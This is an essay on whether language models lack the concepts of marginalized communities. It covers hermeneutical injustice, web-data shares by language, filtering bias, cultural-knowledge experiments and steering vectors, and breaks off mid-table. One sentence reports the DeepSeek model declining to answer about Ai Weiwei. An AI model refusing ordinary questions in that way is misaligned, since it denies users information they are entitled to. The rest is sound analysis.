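# Do Language Models Lack the Concepts Needed to Represent Marginalized Experiences?

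## What it means for a person or a model to lack a concept

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, much of it in English for most well-known models. Some philosophers and language researchers argue that these models lack the concepts that less powerful communities use to describe their lives. Others think the models have these concepts but don't use them, or have them only as outsiders write about them. These communities include speakers of languages with little digital text, people whose customs few websites describe, and groups of English speakers such as disabled, autistic, queer and non-binary people.

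The dispute takes much of its vocabulary from philosophers who study how people can be wronged as knowers. The central term here is *hermeneutical injustice*, which the British philosopher Miranda Fricker popularized in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. "Hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation, and a community's hermeneutical resources are the words, concepts and stories its members use to interpret experience. People suffer a hermeneutical injustice when they cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot get others to understand it, because society has unfairly shut them out of shaping its shared concepts.

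### Carmita Wood and the missing name

Fricker's best-known example is the real case of Carmita Wood, who resigned in the mid-1970s as administrative assistant to a Cornell University professor. The stress of fending off his sexual advances had made her physically ill, according to Baker (2005) in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, a documentary history. Time magazine reports that the university had refused her request for a transfer. Wood then applied for unemployment benefit, but New York State turned her down. Three Cornell activists, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), reported in *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release, that the state service had called her reasons for leaving "personal" and "non-compelling".

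On Fricker's account, Wood lacked a concept with which to understand the experience for what it was. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, describes Wood as upset, intimidated and confused, but aware that these ways of understanding the experience did not capture it. The nearest idea in general use, flirting, made the professor's conduct sound harmless.

Wood sought help from Cornell's Human Affairs Program, where Lin Farley taught a course on women and work. Farley's students had already compared their experiences in class and found that every one of them had quit or lost a job because of how men behaved at work. Farley, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné planned a "speak-out" where women would testify in public, and the three coined the term "sexual harassment" while preparing the publicity. Baker records that 275 women came to the event on May 4, 1975,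 and that about twenty spoke.

The documents do not fit the philosophical account neatly. In the press release, Wood describes the conduct plainly ("Pinching, rubbing, leering") and calls such conditions "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". She had already been talking with the activists, so we can't tell from the quotation what she could have put into words alone. But it suggests that ordinary vocabulary was enough to list the acts. The new term added the claim that these acts were all one kind of wrong, found in many workplaces, for which an employer should answer.

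Other women had reached much of that idea in a different way. A federal court ruled on Paulette Barnes's lawsuit in August 1974, months before anyone at Cornell coined the term. Barnes was one of three African American women among the six plaintiffs in the leading early cases, and Baker argues that their familiarity with race discrimination helped them see sexual coercion at work as discrimination too. Five of the six trial courts rejected the claim, reasoning that the problem was personal. So the concept was probably never entirely missing, and some of Wood's trouble may have come from institutions that would not accept it.

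### Not being understood and not being believed

Fricker separates hermeneutical injustice from *testimonial injustice*, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker 2017) illustrates testimonial injustice with the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of having killed Dickie Greenleaf. Greenleaf's father understands the accusation but dismisses it because he sees Marge as a hysterical, lovelorn woman. By contrast, if Fricker's reading of Wood's case is right, even a sympathetic official would have struggled to understand her complaint.

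The two wrongs have different causes, so they need different remedies. Marge would have been spared if Greenleaf had been less prejudiced. Hermeneutical injustice comes from what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalization, in which some groups have less than a fair chance to contribute to the common stock of ideas, so a hearer can sincerely try to understand and still fail. Each wrong also makes the other worse. When hearers keep discounting what members of a group report, the group's ideas do not enter general use, and its members then have more trouble explaining their next experience.

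### Missing for everyone, or only for outsiders

Critics of Fricker objected that marginalized groups often understand their own experiences very well. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) gives the example of Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender (has no gender). Ford understands the experience of being agender, and other members of LGBTQ+ communities may easily understand it too, but strangers are baffled. The harm lies entirely in the failure to communicate the experience. Goetze still counts this as the same basic injustice that Wood suffered, because in both cases someone cannot understand an important experience when it matters.

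Much of the disagreement was about what Fricker meant by the "collective" resource. José Medina took it to be the union of all groups' resources. Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson took it to be a single set of concepts on which everyone depends, so that a gap would impair everyone's understanding equally. Fricker's own answer is that it is the intersection of the groups' resources, containing only what nearly everybody can use and expect others to understand. A language model's training text resembles the union, because it includes whatever any community has published digitally, though in very unequal amounts. It may therefore contain concepts that most people have never encountered.

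Fricker arranges the cases along a scale. Wood's case is at the "maximal" end, where nobody has the concept. Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the "minimal" end. A religious fanatic is stalking him, and he could explain this to almost anyone, but the police have no box for it on their form. In the "midway" cases, a whole community has a working concept that outsiders lack. Fricker takes one from Mike Phillips and Trevor Phillips, who wrote about growing up in post-war Britain as children of Caribbean immigrants. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers, who already saw themselves as British citizens and so thought there was nothing to accept or reject. The idea of a black British citizen took a long time to take hold among white people.

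Fricker attributes the delay mainly to misfortune, but some philosophers attribute it to refusal. Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes *willful hermeneutical ignorance*, in which people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge interpretive tools that others have developed from life at the margins. Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, adds *contributory injustice*, which people commit when they keep using prejudiced concepts even though better ones, made by the people concerned, are available. The speaker then has the concept and uses it correctly, but still cannot add to what the wider community knows.

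Fricker accepts that a hearer who resists a concept out of self-interest is to blame for their own part in the injustice, but she holds that the injustice as a whole remains structural, with no individual perpetrator. She also distinguishes lacking a concept from lacking a fact. British films about the Second World War left out the black Caribbean and African soldiers who had fought in it, and much of white Britain forgot them, though nobody lacked the concepts needed to know that they had existed. The same distinction matters when a model answers wrongly about some community, because the model may lack a fact rather than a concept.

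A group may prefer to keep its concepts to itself. The writer Alice Walker recalled that her parents, living under segregation in the American South, discussed white people as if they were the weather, and Fricker suggests that such private understandings can be a source of strength. A concept can also be widely available but crowded out by a misleading one, so that people's understanding is distorted even though the concept isn't missing.

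### What a model learns from text

How a concept might get into a model, or fail to, depends on how the model learns. The outline that follows draws on Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field. A model works with *tokens*, pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words, from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

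P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the model should give "be" the highest probability. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected calculations whose results depend on numerical weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Developers do this in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *post-training*, developers train it further on selected examples of prompts and good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favors answers its makers regard as helpful, honest and harmless. A community's vocabulary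 can thus be filtered twice, first by what people have written and then by what a much smaller number of people prefer to read.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through many layers of calculation, each drawing on the surrounding tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. They reflect meaning to a surprising extent because, as linguists had proposed long before, words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a famous finding from Word2vec, a small forerunner of today's models. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Larger models can also adjust a word's numbers to fit its sentence. In "Edith got a toy lion for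 her birthday", Grindrod suggests, the numbers for "lion" might move away from *dangerous* and toward *cuddly*.

A model learns about a word from the words that appear around it in the training text, without anyone having to define the word. What it learns therefore depends on who happened to write about the subject.

### A missing word and a missing concept

Hindi has separate words for a father's elder brother, *tau*, and a father's younger brother, *chacha*. English calls both of them "uncle". This is a *lexical gap* because English has no single word for either relation, but any English speaker can say "my father's elder brother" and reason correctly about him. The English phrase doesn't convey the seniority a tau has in many Hindi-speaking families, which shapes how younger relatives address him and whose advice they seek.

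In a *conceptual gap*, a person or model lacks the word for an idea and also fails to grasp the idea when a phrase describes it. Someone lacks more than a label if they have heard the definition of *tau* but still apply the word to a mother's brother, or cannot work out which of two men is the tau from a description of the family. This distinction is easy to miss in language models, because a missing or mistranslated word is easy to spot but is weak evidence by itself about whether the model has the concept. Kinship terms have therefore been used to build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

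Wood's case falls between the two. She could describe the pinching and the leering, so her problem was not simply a missing concept. But describing each act was not the same as seeing them all as instances of one wrong, and a dictionary of single words would not have helped her.

### Five tests of whether a model has a concept

People mean different things by "having a concept", but five tests of what a model can do cover most of what researchers look for. The concept of sexual harassment can illustrate all five.

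The easiest is *recognition*, which means picking the right term when someone offers it. For example, a researcher gives the model an account of Wood's job and asks whether the professor's conduct was flirting, bullying or sexual harassment. A correct choice is only weak evidence that the model has the concept, because the training data may have included nearly the same passage, or the model may be responding to a superficial cue in the wording.

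*Production* is harder, because the model has to supply the term, or an adequate phrase, when the situation calls for it and nobody has used the term. A user might write that her supervisor kept touching her and ask for help with a letter telling the benefits office why she resigned. A model that cites "personal reasons" in the letter has failed, even if it would have chosen "sexual harassment" from a list.

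A model passes on *inference* if it draws the right conclusions in cases unlike those it has learned from. The 1975 press release contains a good test case. Janet Oestreich, a bartender and waitress, reported sexual intimidation by customers, whom employers expected her to tolerate because "the customer is always right". Someone who had learned the concept only from stories about bosses would have to see that it also applies to customers, and that dependence on tips can give a customer some of the power that a boss has over wages. Millière and Buckner warn against reading such results too quickly in either direction. Models that do well on a standard problem sometimes fail when a researcher makes a trivial change to it, which suggests that they memorized patterns. But a failure may also come from something unrelated to the ability being tested.

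In the *intervention* test, researchers first check whether a simple program, called a probe, can read the concept off the model's activations. They then change those activations and see whether the output changes as it should. The second step is needed because a model may encode information that doesn't affect its output. In a clear demonstration, researchers trained a model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, found that its activations encoded the state of the board, and altered them to flip a single square. The model's next move then fitted the altered board.

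Results for large models and everyday concepts are less clear. In the best-known case, researchers found a pattern in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They strengthened it until the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod takes such experiments as evidence that the patterns help cause the output, but notes that researchers usually have to strengthen them well beyond their normal level, which often makes the model produce nonsense. Probes can also mislead. Some that seemed to detect whether a model treats a statement as true did worse than chance once researchers negated the statements. Passing the intervention test therefore shows that something in the model affects its output, but showing that it matches the concept as a community uses it takes further argument.

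The *acceptance* test is whether people who live the experience would accept the model's use of the concept. It is the hardest test to run because communities disagree among themselves. Farley held that sexual harassment arose from men's need to control women's labor. Freada Klein, who co-founded another of the first organizations against sexual harassment, criticized Farley for leaving out class and race. A model that expressed either one's view would have displeased the other. A reasonable standard would be that people with the experience recognize the model's use as competent, even if they don't share every view it expresses.

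### Which tests are enough

How much passing a test for a concept proves depends on one's theory of meaning, and most of the main theories in Millière and Buckner give different answers. Cappelen and Dever argue that if our ordinary practice leads us to say that a model answers questions, we are justified in ascribing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves, without examining its internal workings. On a view like theirs, consistent success at recognition, production and inference should be enough to show that a model has the concept.

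Others think that a concept's meaning consists in its connections with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of this view for language models and point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though they have no obvious object to point at. The meaning of such terms should depend mostly on inference. Critics reply that statistical associations between words may only imitate these connections.

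For philosophers who think of concepts as internal representations, having a concept also requires an internal state that carries information about the thing it represents and guides what the system does. Researchers must intervene on the state to test whether it guides behavior. The state must also be able to misrepresent the thing, so it must have the function of tracking it, not just correlate with it. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give a model's internal states this function, because it selects them for their contribution to factually accurate answers.

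Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a very different answer. They held that a word refers to something through a chain of use going back to when people first named it, so a speaker can be ignorant or mistaken about the thing and still refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models, arguing that a model's words could refer to things so long as the model counts as part of the linguistic community. A model might then refer to taus while getting almost everything about them wrong. It is disputed whether models can belong to such a community without intentions of their own. Even if they can, this kind of reference would do little to help someone in Wood's position, who needed the benefits office to understand the complaint and not just repeat the term.

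None of these theories makes having a concept depend on the approval of the people it describes. That requirement comes from the literature on injustice, where Fricker endorses Sandra Harding's advice to "start thought from marginalized lives". It can catch errors that the other tests cannot, because a model could recognize, produce and reason with a concept the way well-informed outsiders do, and only the people the concept describes would notice what was wrong.

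Some philosophers and linguists think that no such test could show that a model has concepts. They start from an old problem about dictionaries. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in that position and cannot learn meaning at all. Titus argues that sensitivity to statistics explains models' behavior better than any grasp of meaning does. Millière and Buckner reply that some skeptics confuse the task a system was trained on with everything it can do, and that only studying the trained model can settle what it has learned. Lederman and Mahowald take a position in between, treating models as a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

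The skeptics may be right, but their argument applies equally to every concept. If text without experience of the world cannot teach meaning, then a model lacks both "uncle" and *tau*, and the argument cannot explain why models would serve some communities worse than others. A skeptic can still ask about that difference by asking whether people who rely on a model's text come to understand an experience as those who live it would describe it.

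## The view that the concepts are missing

The argument that models lack some communities' concepts is based on how models learn. A model learns what a word means from the text around it, so it has to see people use the word competently and fairly often. Some communities have put little text online, and developers discard some of it. A model trained on the rest will fail to learn some of these communities' concepts and so be unable to express them.

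This view, unlike general skepticism about models, would explain why a model might handle "uncle" well and *tau* badly. If the concepts are missing, better prompts won't bring them out, and developers will have to find new training data.

### How much text each language has

Much of the text that models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of public web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each widely spoken language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below is the first share divided by the second.

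| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Many other languages have far smaller shares. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which presents a dataset for Indian languages, reports that Hindi makes up only 0.2% of Common Crawl. Malayalam made up 0.017% of one crawl. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Tagalog has a share of 0.010% despite having roughly 80 million speakers. Czech has a larger share than Arabic.

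These figures vary widely by source. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Bengali at 0.1%. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from a group that studies languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of web pages, Bengali at 1.5% and Hindi at 3.8%. W3Techs counts sites while OBDILCI counts pages, and OBDILCI estimates some of its figures instead of measuring them. OBDILCI's figure for Hindi drops to 0.75% when it includes only the million most visited sites.

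If OBDILCI is right about Hindi, the language's share of the web is nearly twenty times its share of Common Crawl. Models would still be trained on little Hindi, but because crawlers miss most of what is online, which is easier to fix than a shortage of Hindi writing. Common Crawl has started asking volunteers for addresses of pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports more than 4,700 additions so far. He also says the software Common Crawl uses to label languages can identify only 160 languages, so thousands of smaller ones cannot appear in its statistics.

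*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025), the broadest survey of the problem, scores 7,613 languages on two scales. "Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with how securely the language is passing to the next generation. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives and a large online library of datasets and models. About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored high on vitality but low on digitality, and the paper calls these "Invisible Giants". They are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages tend to be well represented online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little digital text, whereas Icelandic has a large digital presence for its roughly 320,000 speakers.

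Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial history and object to the usual term *low-resource language*, meaning a language with little digital text or labelled data for training. They think the term makes the shortage sound natural, when institutions chose to invest in some languages and not others. They also expect that if models work badly in a language, its speakers will use it less online, leaving the next models even less to learn from.

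The label "giants" is misleading, though. Khanna and Li describe these languages as having millions of speakers, but a language qualifies by scoring above the median on vitality and below it on digitality. Only a few hundred of the world's languages have at least a million speakers, so most of the 2,000 cannot fit that description. Khanna and Li also conclude that models cannot represent the knowledge of communities whose languages are missing from the data. Their survey supports the premise that data is scarce, but they did not test any models, so the conclusion remains open.

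A language's share of the web is also a poor measure of how much a community has written. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's tiny share to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. A model could learn a good deal about Filipino life from what Filipinos write in English, even if it saw no Tagalog. The same applies to any community whose members publish in a second language, although some of their meaning may be lost.

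### What filters remove

For groups who already write in English, such as disabled or queer people, the argument rests more on filtering. Before training a model, developers remove crawled pages that look like spam, contain words on a blocklist, or get a low quality score from a program. A blocklist of sexual words can remove a support forum for gay teenagers as easily as pornography.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the blocklist for C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that many developers have used, had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text in African American English and pages mentioning gay and lesbian people. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers. The filter tended to favor papers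 from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

Both studies show that filtering changes the mix of text a model is trained on, and the change is probably harmful. A model trained on fewer pages by gay authors represents less reliably how they describe their lives. But many such pages remain, along with much that other people have written about gay people. In a language with as much text as English, filtering is more likely to skew a concept than to prevent the model from forming it.

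### Language modeling bias

Some critics think more text would not be enough, because the technology itself favors certain languages. Khanna and Li adopt the term *language modeling bias*, which Helm and colleagues introduced in 2024. A technology has this bias if its design makes it less accurate in some languages, so that speakers of those languages have to simplify or adapt what they say when they use it. The definition deliberately excludes shortages of data, and it covers dictionaries and translation systems as well as language models.

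Many of the examples come from kinship. The Māori word *teina* means a younger sibling of the speaker's own sex, so a man uses it for a brother and a woman for a sister. Helm and colleagues gloss it as an elder sibling, but the word for that is *tuakana*. Mistakes like this can easily mislead a person, or a model, learning about a language from text. In South India, a speaker may have to choose among 16 words where English has only "cousin," depending on such things as the cousin's sex and age and whether the relation is through the mother or the father. Choosing correctly is part of ordinary politeness.

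Critics mainly object that developers often add a new language by fitting it into a structure built for English. The clearest case is the multilingual lexical database, a kind of dictionary for computers that links words with the same meaning across many languages. Several of these databases take their list of about 100,000 meanings from WordNet, which researchers built for English. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, but the English list has only "rice". The database therefore links all these words, and a program that relies on it can mistranslate the Swahili word for uncooked rice as the Japanese word for cooked rice. Adding more languages to such a database would repeat the fault with each one. Helm and colleagues conclude that speakers should help design language resources from the start.

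The charge fits databases better than it fits language models. A database can't represent an idea that isn't on its fixed list of meanings. A language model has no such list and can in principle learn a distinction from any text that draws it. Helm and colleagues accept that learning from text avoids obvious favoritism, but they cite evidence that the usual design of language models handles some common word orders less well, and that the way models split words slows learning in languages with complex word forms. If so, some languages need more text than English does to reach the same standard, and many of them have much less.

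The kinship examples don't establish a conceptual gap either. They are lexical gaps, and English speakers can describe each of the 16 cousins in a phrase. In one of the translation errors, a widely used system translated "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence meaning "My elder brother is three years younger than me". Hungarian has a general word for "brother", but people rarely use it, and the system apparently chose a more frequent word that means only an elder brother. Hungarian also has an everyday word for a younger brother, *öcs*, which would have been correct. The English sentence contained the information needed to choose it, but the system failed to use that information. This is a real failure, but it doesn't tell us whether the system lacked the concept of a younger brother or just chose the wrong word for it.

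### Smiling warriors

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, define *generative hermeneutical ignorance* as a system's lack of the interpretive frameworks needed to understand human experiences, which leads it to erase or misportray marginalized groups. They think it differs from ordinary hermeneutical injustice because it comes from the limits of the models, which have neither bodies nor a cultural upbringing. People who misunderstand each other can talk and learn, but a model's developers may never notice what it gets wrong. Kay and colleagues add that the raters who help fine-tune models may not notice either, and that an absent culture is even harder to spot than a misrepresented one.

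Kay and colleagues use the example of a set of Midjourney images, discussed by a blogger in March 2023, that show a time traveler's group selfies with people from different periods. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors grin broadly at the camera, and in one picture Spanish conquistadors smile alongside Aztec warriors. The blogger saw the grins as a modern American habit applied to all of history, and contrasted them with historical photographs and with customs around smiling in places such as Eastern Europe. Kay and colleagues agree that the model has erased part of these groups' cultural experience, and that showing the conquistadors as cheerful also hides a history of violence.

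The pictures are insensitive, but they are weak evidence of a missing concept. Midjourney represented the groups well enough to show them in traditional clothing, but it got wrong how they would behave in front of a camera. Kay and colleagues themselves call this "misrecognition", José Medina's term for cases where a group is visible but misunderstood, rather than not seen at all. The request may also have caused some of the trouble, because people usually smile in selfies, so a selfie with samurai combines two conflicting sets of habits. A better test would be to request a formal portrait of the same warriors. If the grins disappeared, the model would have a more suitable idea of how to portray these people but would have failed to use it in the selfies.

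### Erasure and the Akan questions

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, reads generative hermeneutical ignorance more strictly, to mean that the system lacks or cannot reproduce some of what a community needs to make sense of its life. He adds a further injustice, *generative hermeneutical erasure*, which concerns the effect on people as such systems spread. A model answers in the statistically dominant terms and presents them as objective. As a community comes to rely on it for teaching and information, the community's own ways of explaining things lose influence and may eventually disappear.

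Mollema explains why this would matter with an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A door can turn only if its hinges stay put, and we can question or investigate some things only if others stay fixed. Certain concepts play this role in a community's thinking. Once "sexual harassment" was firmly established as a serious wrong, women could ask whether a particular act counted as harassment and accuse someone with confidence. Erasure would loosen concepts that people had relied on.

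Mollema illustrates the danger with concepts of the Akan people of Ghana. *Okra* is what gives life to the body, *sunsum* is a principle that activates a person but does not itself perceive, *mogya* is blood as the social nature of a human being, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?". None of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. Mollema grants that a model can define these words, but thinks this is irrelevant because the model will not use them to explain anything unless someone asks.

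That concession counts against the view that the concepts are missing. A model that can define *sunsum* on request has at least some knowledge of it, and when it leaves the concept out of other answers, it is not using that knowledge. The test was also easy to fail, because Mollema asked general questions in English without mentioning Ghana. He accepts that a model need not give Akan answers by default. A more informative test would ask in Twi, a language many Akan people speak, or have the user mention an Akan family, and then check whether the model could reason with the concepts. If it mentioned *ntoro* but drew the wrong conclusions about which relatives share it, that would be evidence of a real gap.

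Another of Mollema's examples has even less to do with missing concepts. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, it declined to answer. A refusal on a sensitive subject looks more like deliberate restriction than ignorance. Such refusals could still lead to erasure, since people cannot discuss what they never hear about. So Mollema may be right about the harm even if the models have the concepts. But the claim that people will lose these concepts needs evidence about people, and four questions to a chatbot cannot provide it.

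### Is rare the same as unlearned?

The evidence so far shows that some languages have little text and that models misuse or ignore some concepts, but not that the first causes the second. Even a tiny percentage of a training collection can be a lot of text. Dolma, an open collection, contains about three trillion tokens. If 0.010% of a collection that size were in Tagalog, the model would be trained on 300 million Tagalog tokens, more than most people read in a lifetime. A concept that came up once in every million of those tokens would appear about 300 times, but one that came up once in every hundred million would appear only three times, and the model might well fail to learn it. Scarcity should therefore most harm specialized or private concepts in small languages, and do much less harm to everyday ones such as words for relatives.

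Models could plausibly fail to learn rare material because they forget during training, as each new batch of text changes the same weights. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Chang and colleagues suggesting that a model retains a fact only if the fact comes up again before the model has forgotten it. If so, adding more training text wouldn't help a community whose share of the text stayed the same, because mentions of it would be just as far apart. The model might encounter a concept hundreds of times and forget it each time. This is probably the best support for inferring that models lack concepts that are rare in their training text. However, the paper also cites evidence that larger models memorize more, so they can probably retain facts that come up less often.

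Li and colleagues directly tested the link between training data and output. They used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training data, Dolma, is public and searchable. They had it complete sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar sentences about clothing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures and listed the foods and garments mentioned.

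They then searched Dolma for each item to see whether the model could have learned to connect it with that culture in particular. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned the item and the culture near each other and did not mainly discuss other cultures. For each pair they calculated:

contribution score = relevant documents ÷ all documents that mention the item

The researchers classified an item's association with a culture as memorized if that culture's score for the item was much higher than the scores of the other cultures for which the model had produced it. The association between biryani and India met this criterion, for example. As a check, the researchers asked 257 people born in eight of the cultures which items were typical of their own culture, and the answers agreed fairly well with the method's results, especially for clothing.

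The model tended to produce more memorized items for cultures that more documents mentioned. The correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked the cultures identically. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorized item for food, but only 45 did for clothing. Memorized items made up about 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

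This is good evidence that the amount of training text affects what a model produces about a culture. It is weaker evidence for the missing-concepts view, because most of the output was generic. About 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses were items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model offered for at least half of all the cultures. Nearly all the generic garments appeared at least a thousand times more often in Dolma than the memorized ones did. Even for cultures with many memorized items, then, the model usually produced common words in place of distinctive ones.

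The model also sometimes attributed one culture's items to another, such as kimonos to Koreans. The items usually came from a culture with more text and were attributed to one with less. This is a worse mistake than answering "jeans", because it replaces the right answer with a false one. But it still doesn't show whether the model had learned what Koreans traditionally wear.

The experiment couldn't settle that question, because Li and colleagues looked only at the model's completions and could classify an item as memorized only if it appeared there. They did not ask the model to name a Trinidadian dish or to identify one from a description. The prompts may also have encouraged generic answers, which Li and colleagues accept aren't necessarily wrong. A neighbor from Trinidad is probably wearing a T-shirt. Food and clothing are also simpler than the concepts that matter most in this debate.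 A model can learn that Koreans wear the hanbok as a single fact, whereas *ntoro* is tied to beliefs about fathers, inheritance and character.

Models also learn from the stages of training that follow pretraining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in the moral answers of a larger model, OLMo-2-32B, to documents in its training data. Most of the matches came from pretraining, but answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages, possibly because these languages are scarce in the web text and make up a larger share of the later data. A matching phrase doesn't prove that the document shaped the answer, but the pattern suggests that developers may be able to make up for some of the scarcity with a much smaller amount of well-chosen text.

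The view is most convincing for concepts that people rarely or never write down, in any language. Some communities pass on much of what they know by speech, and some prefer to keep it among themselves. If a concept never reached the training data, no prompt could bring it out unless the model could work it out from other concepts it had learned. Even then, the model might be able to use the concept once a user had explained it, much as an English speaker can reason about a *tau* after hearing the definition. But the user would have to explain it every time, and could do so only if they already had the words, which Carmita Wood lacked when she filled in her claim for benefits.

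## The view that the concepts are present but not used

Mollema accepts that ChatGPT can define the Akan concepts it left out of its answers. Some researchers think this is the usual pattern, and that models have learned a lot about life in many communities but answer as if the user belonged to the English-speaking world unless something in the conversation suggests otherwise. If they are right, the fault lies in post-training and in elicitation, meaning how people get a model to use what it has learned.

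Researchers can test this view by giving a model a hint that contains no new facts about a community, such as the name of a country. If the model already has the knowledge, the hint should be enough for it to answer correctly.

### Orange and green pumpkins

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. Japanese people who speak English as a second language often say "green" when asked in English what color a pumpkin is, although they know that American ones are orange. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) found the reverse in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model answered "orange" when asked in Japanese for the color of a pumpkin, but "green" when asked about a pumpkin in Japan. Mentioning Japan gave no information about pumpkins, so the model must already have learned that Japanese ones are green.

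To see how common this is, they tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, usually one American and one local. Some questions asked which of two names the user probably has, or in which of two cities the user probably lives. Others concerned food, customs and laws, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". Each question came in four versions. The prompt was either in English or in the local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), and it either did or didn't include a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models were GPT-4o, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Aya-8b, a model built for multilingual use. The researchers then calculated:

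gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language with no country stated

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya-8b in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the larger Gemma and 35 for the smaller one, and 20 points for the larger Llama and 37 for the smaller one.

The formula compares prompts that differ in both language and context, so part of the gap may come from poor language skills rather than unused knowledge. A gap of 68 points means that Aya-8b was right at most 32% of the time in Bengali, below the 50% expected from guessing. Across all the languages, it gave no usable answer to between 11% and 18% of the questions that stated no country, depending on the topic.

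A variation on the experiment gives better evidence. Putting a single local word in front of the question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, sharply reduced the gap for every model and language. The word "lira" contains no information about which first names are common in Turkey, so that information must already have been in the models.

### Copying activations between prompts

Veselovsky and colleagues next looked for the layers of the smaller Gemma in which the choice of country takes effect. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Suppose an English prompt offers "(1) George, (2) Sergey" as common local names, and the model picks George. A Russian translation labels the same options A and B. The researchers ran the Russian prompt, recorded the activations for its last token after a given layer, and substituted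 them at the same point in the English run. They did this one layer at a time.

When they copied from an early layer, the later layers could still use the English prompt, and the answer barely changed. When they copied from a late layer, the model gave the Russian prompt's answer, including its label, B. When they copied from a layer between about 23 and 30, out of 42, the model became much more likely to answer "2", keeping the English prompt's numbering but switching to the Russian name. Those layers therefore seem to encode a preference for Russian answers that is separate from any particular answer. The effect was stronger when the copied prompt stated a country than when only its language suggested one.

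If the model has such a preference, researchers should be able to add it directly, using a *steering vector*. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model many questions with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and compared its activations at one layer:

v = average activations with the country stated − average activations without it

They then added this vector as the model wrote its answer to a new question:

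steered activations = original activations + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push. Adding the vector made local answers more common, and subtracting it made American ones more common.

### Steering compared with naming the country

The table shows how often the smaller Gemma gave the local answer. CulturalBench is an existing benchmark about customs. The researchers had removed the names of countries from it.

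| Questions | No country stated | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% |
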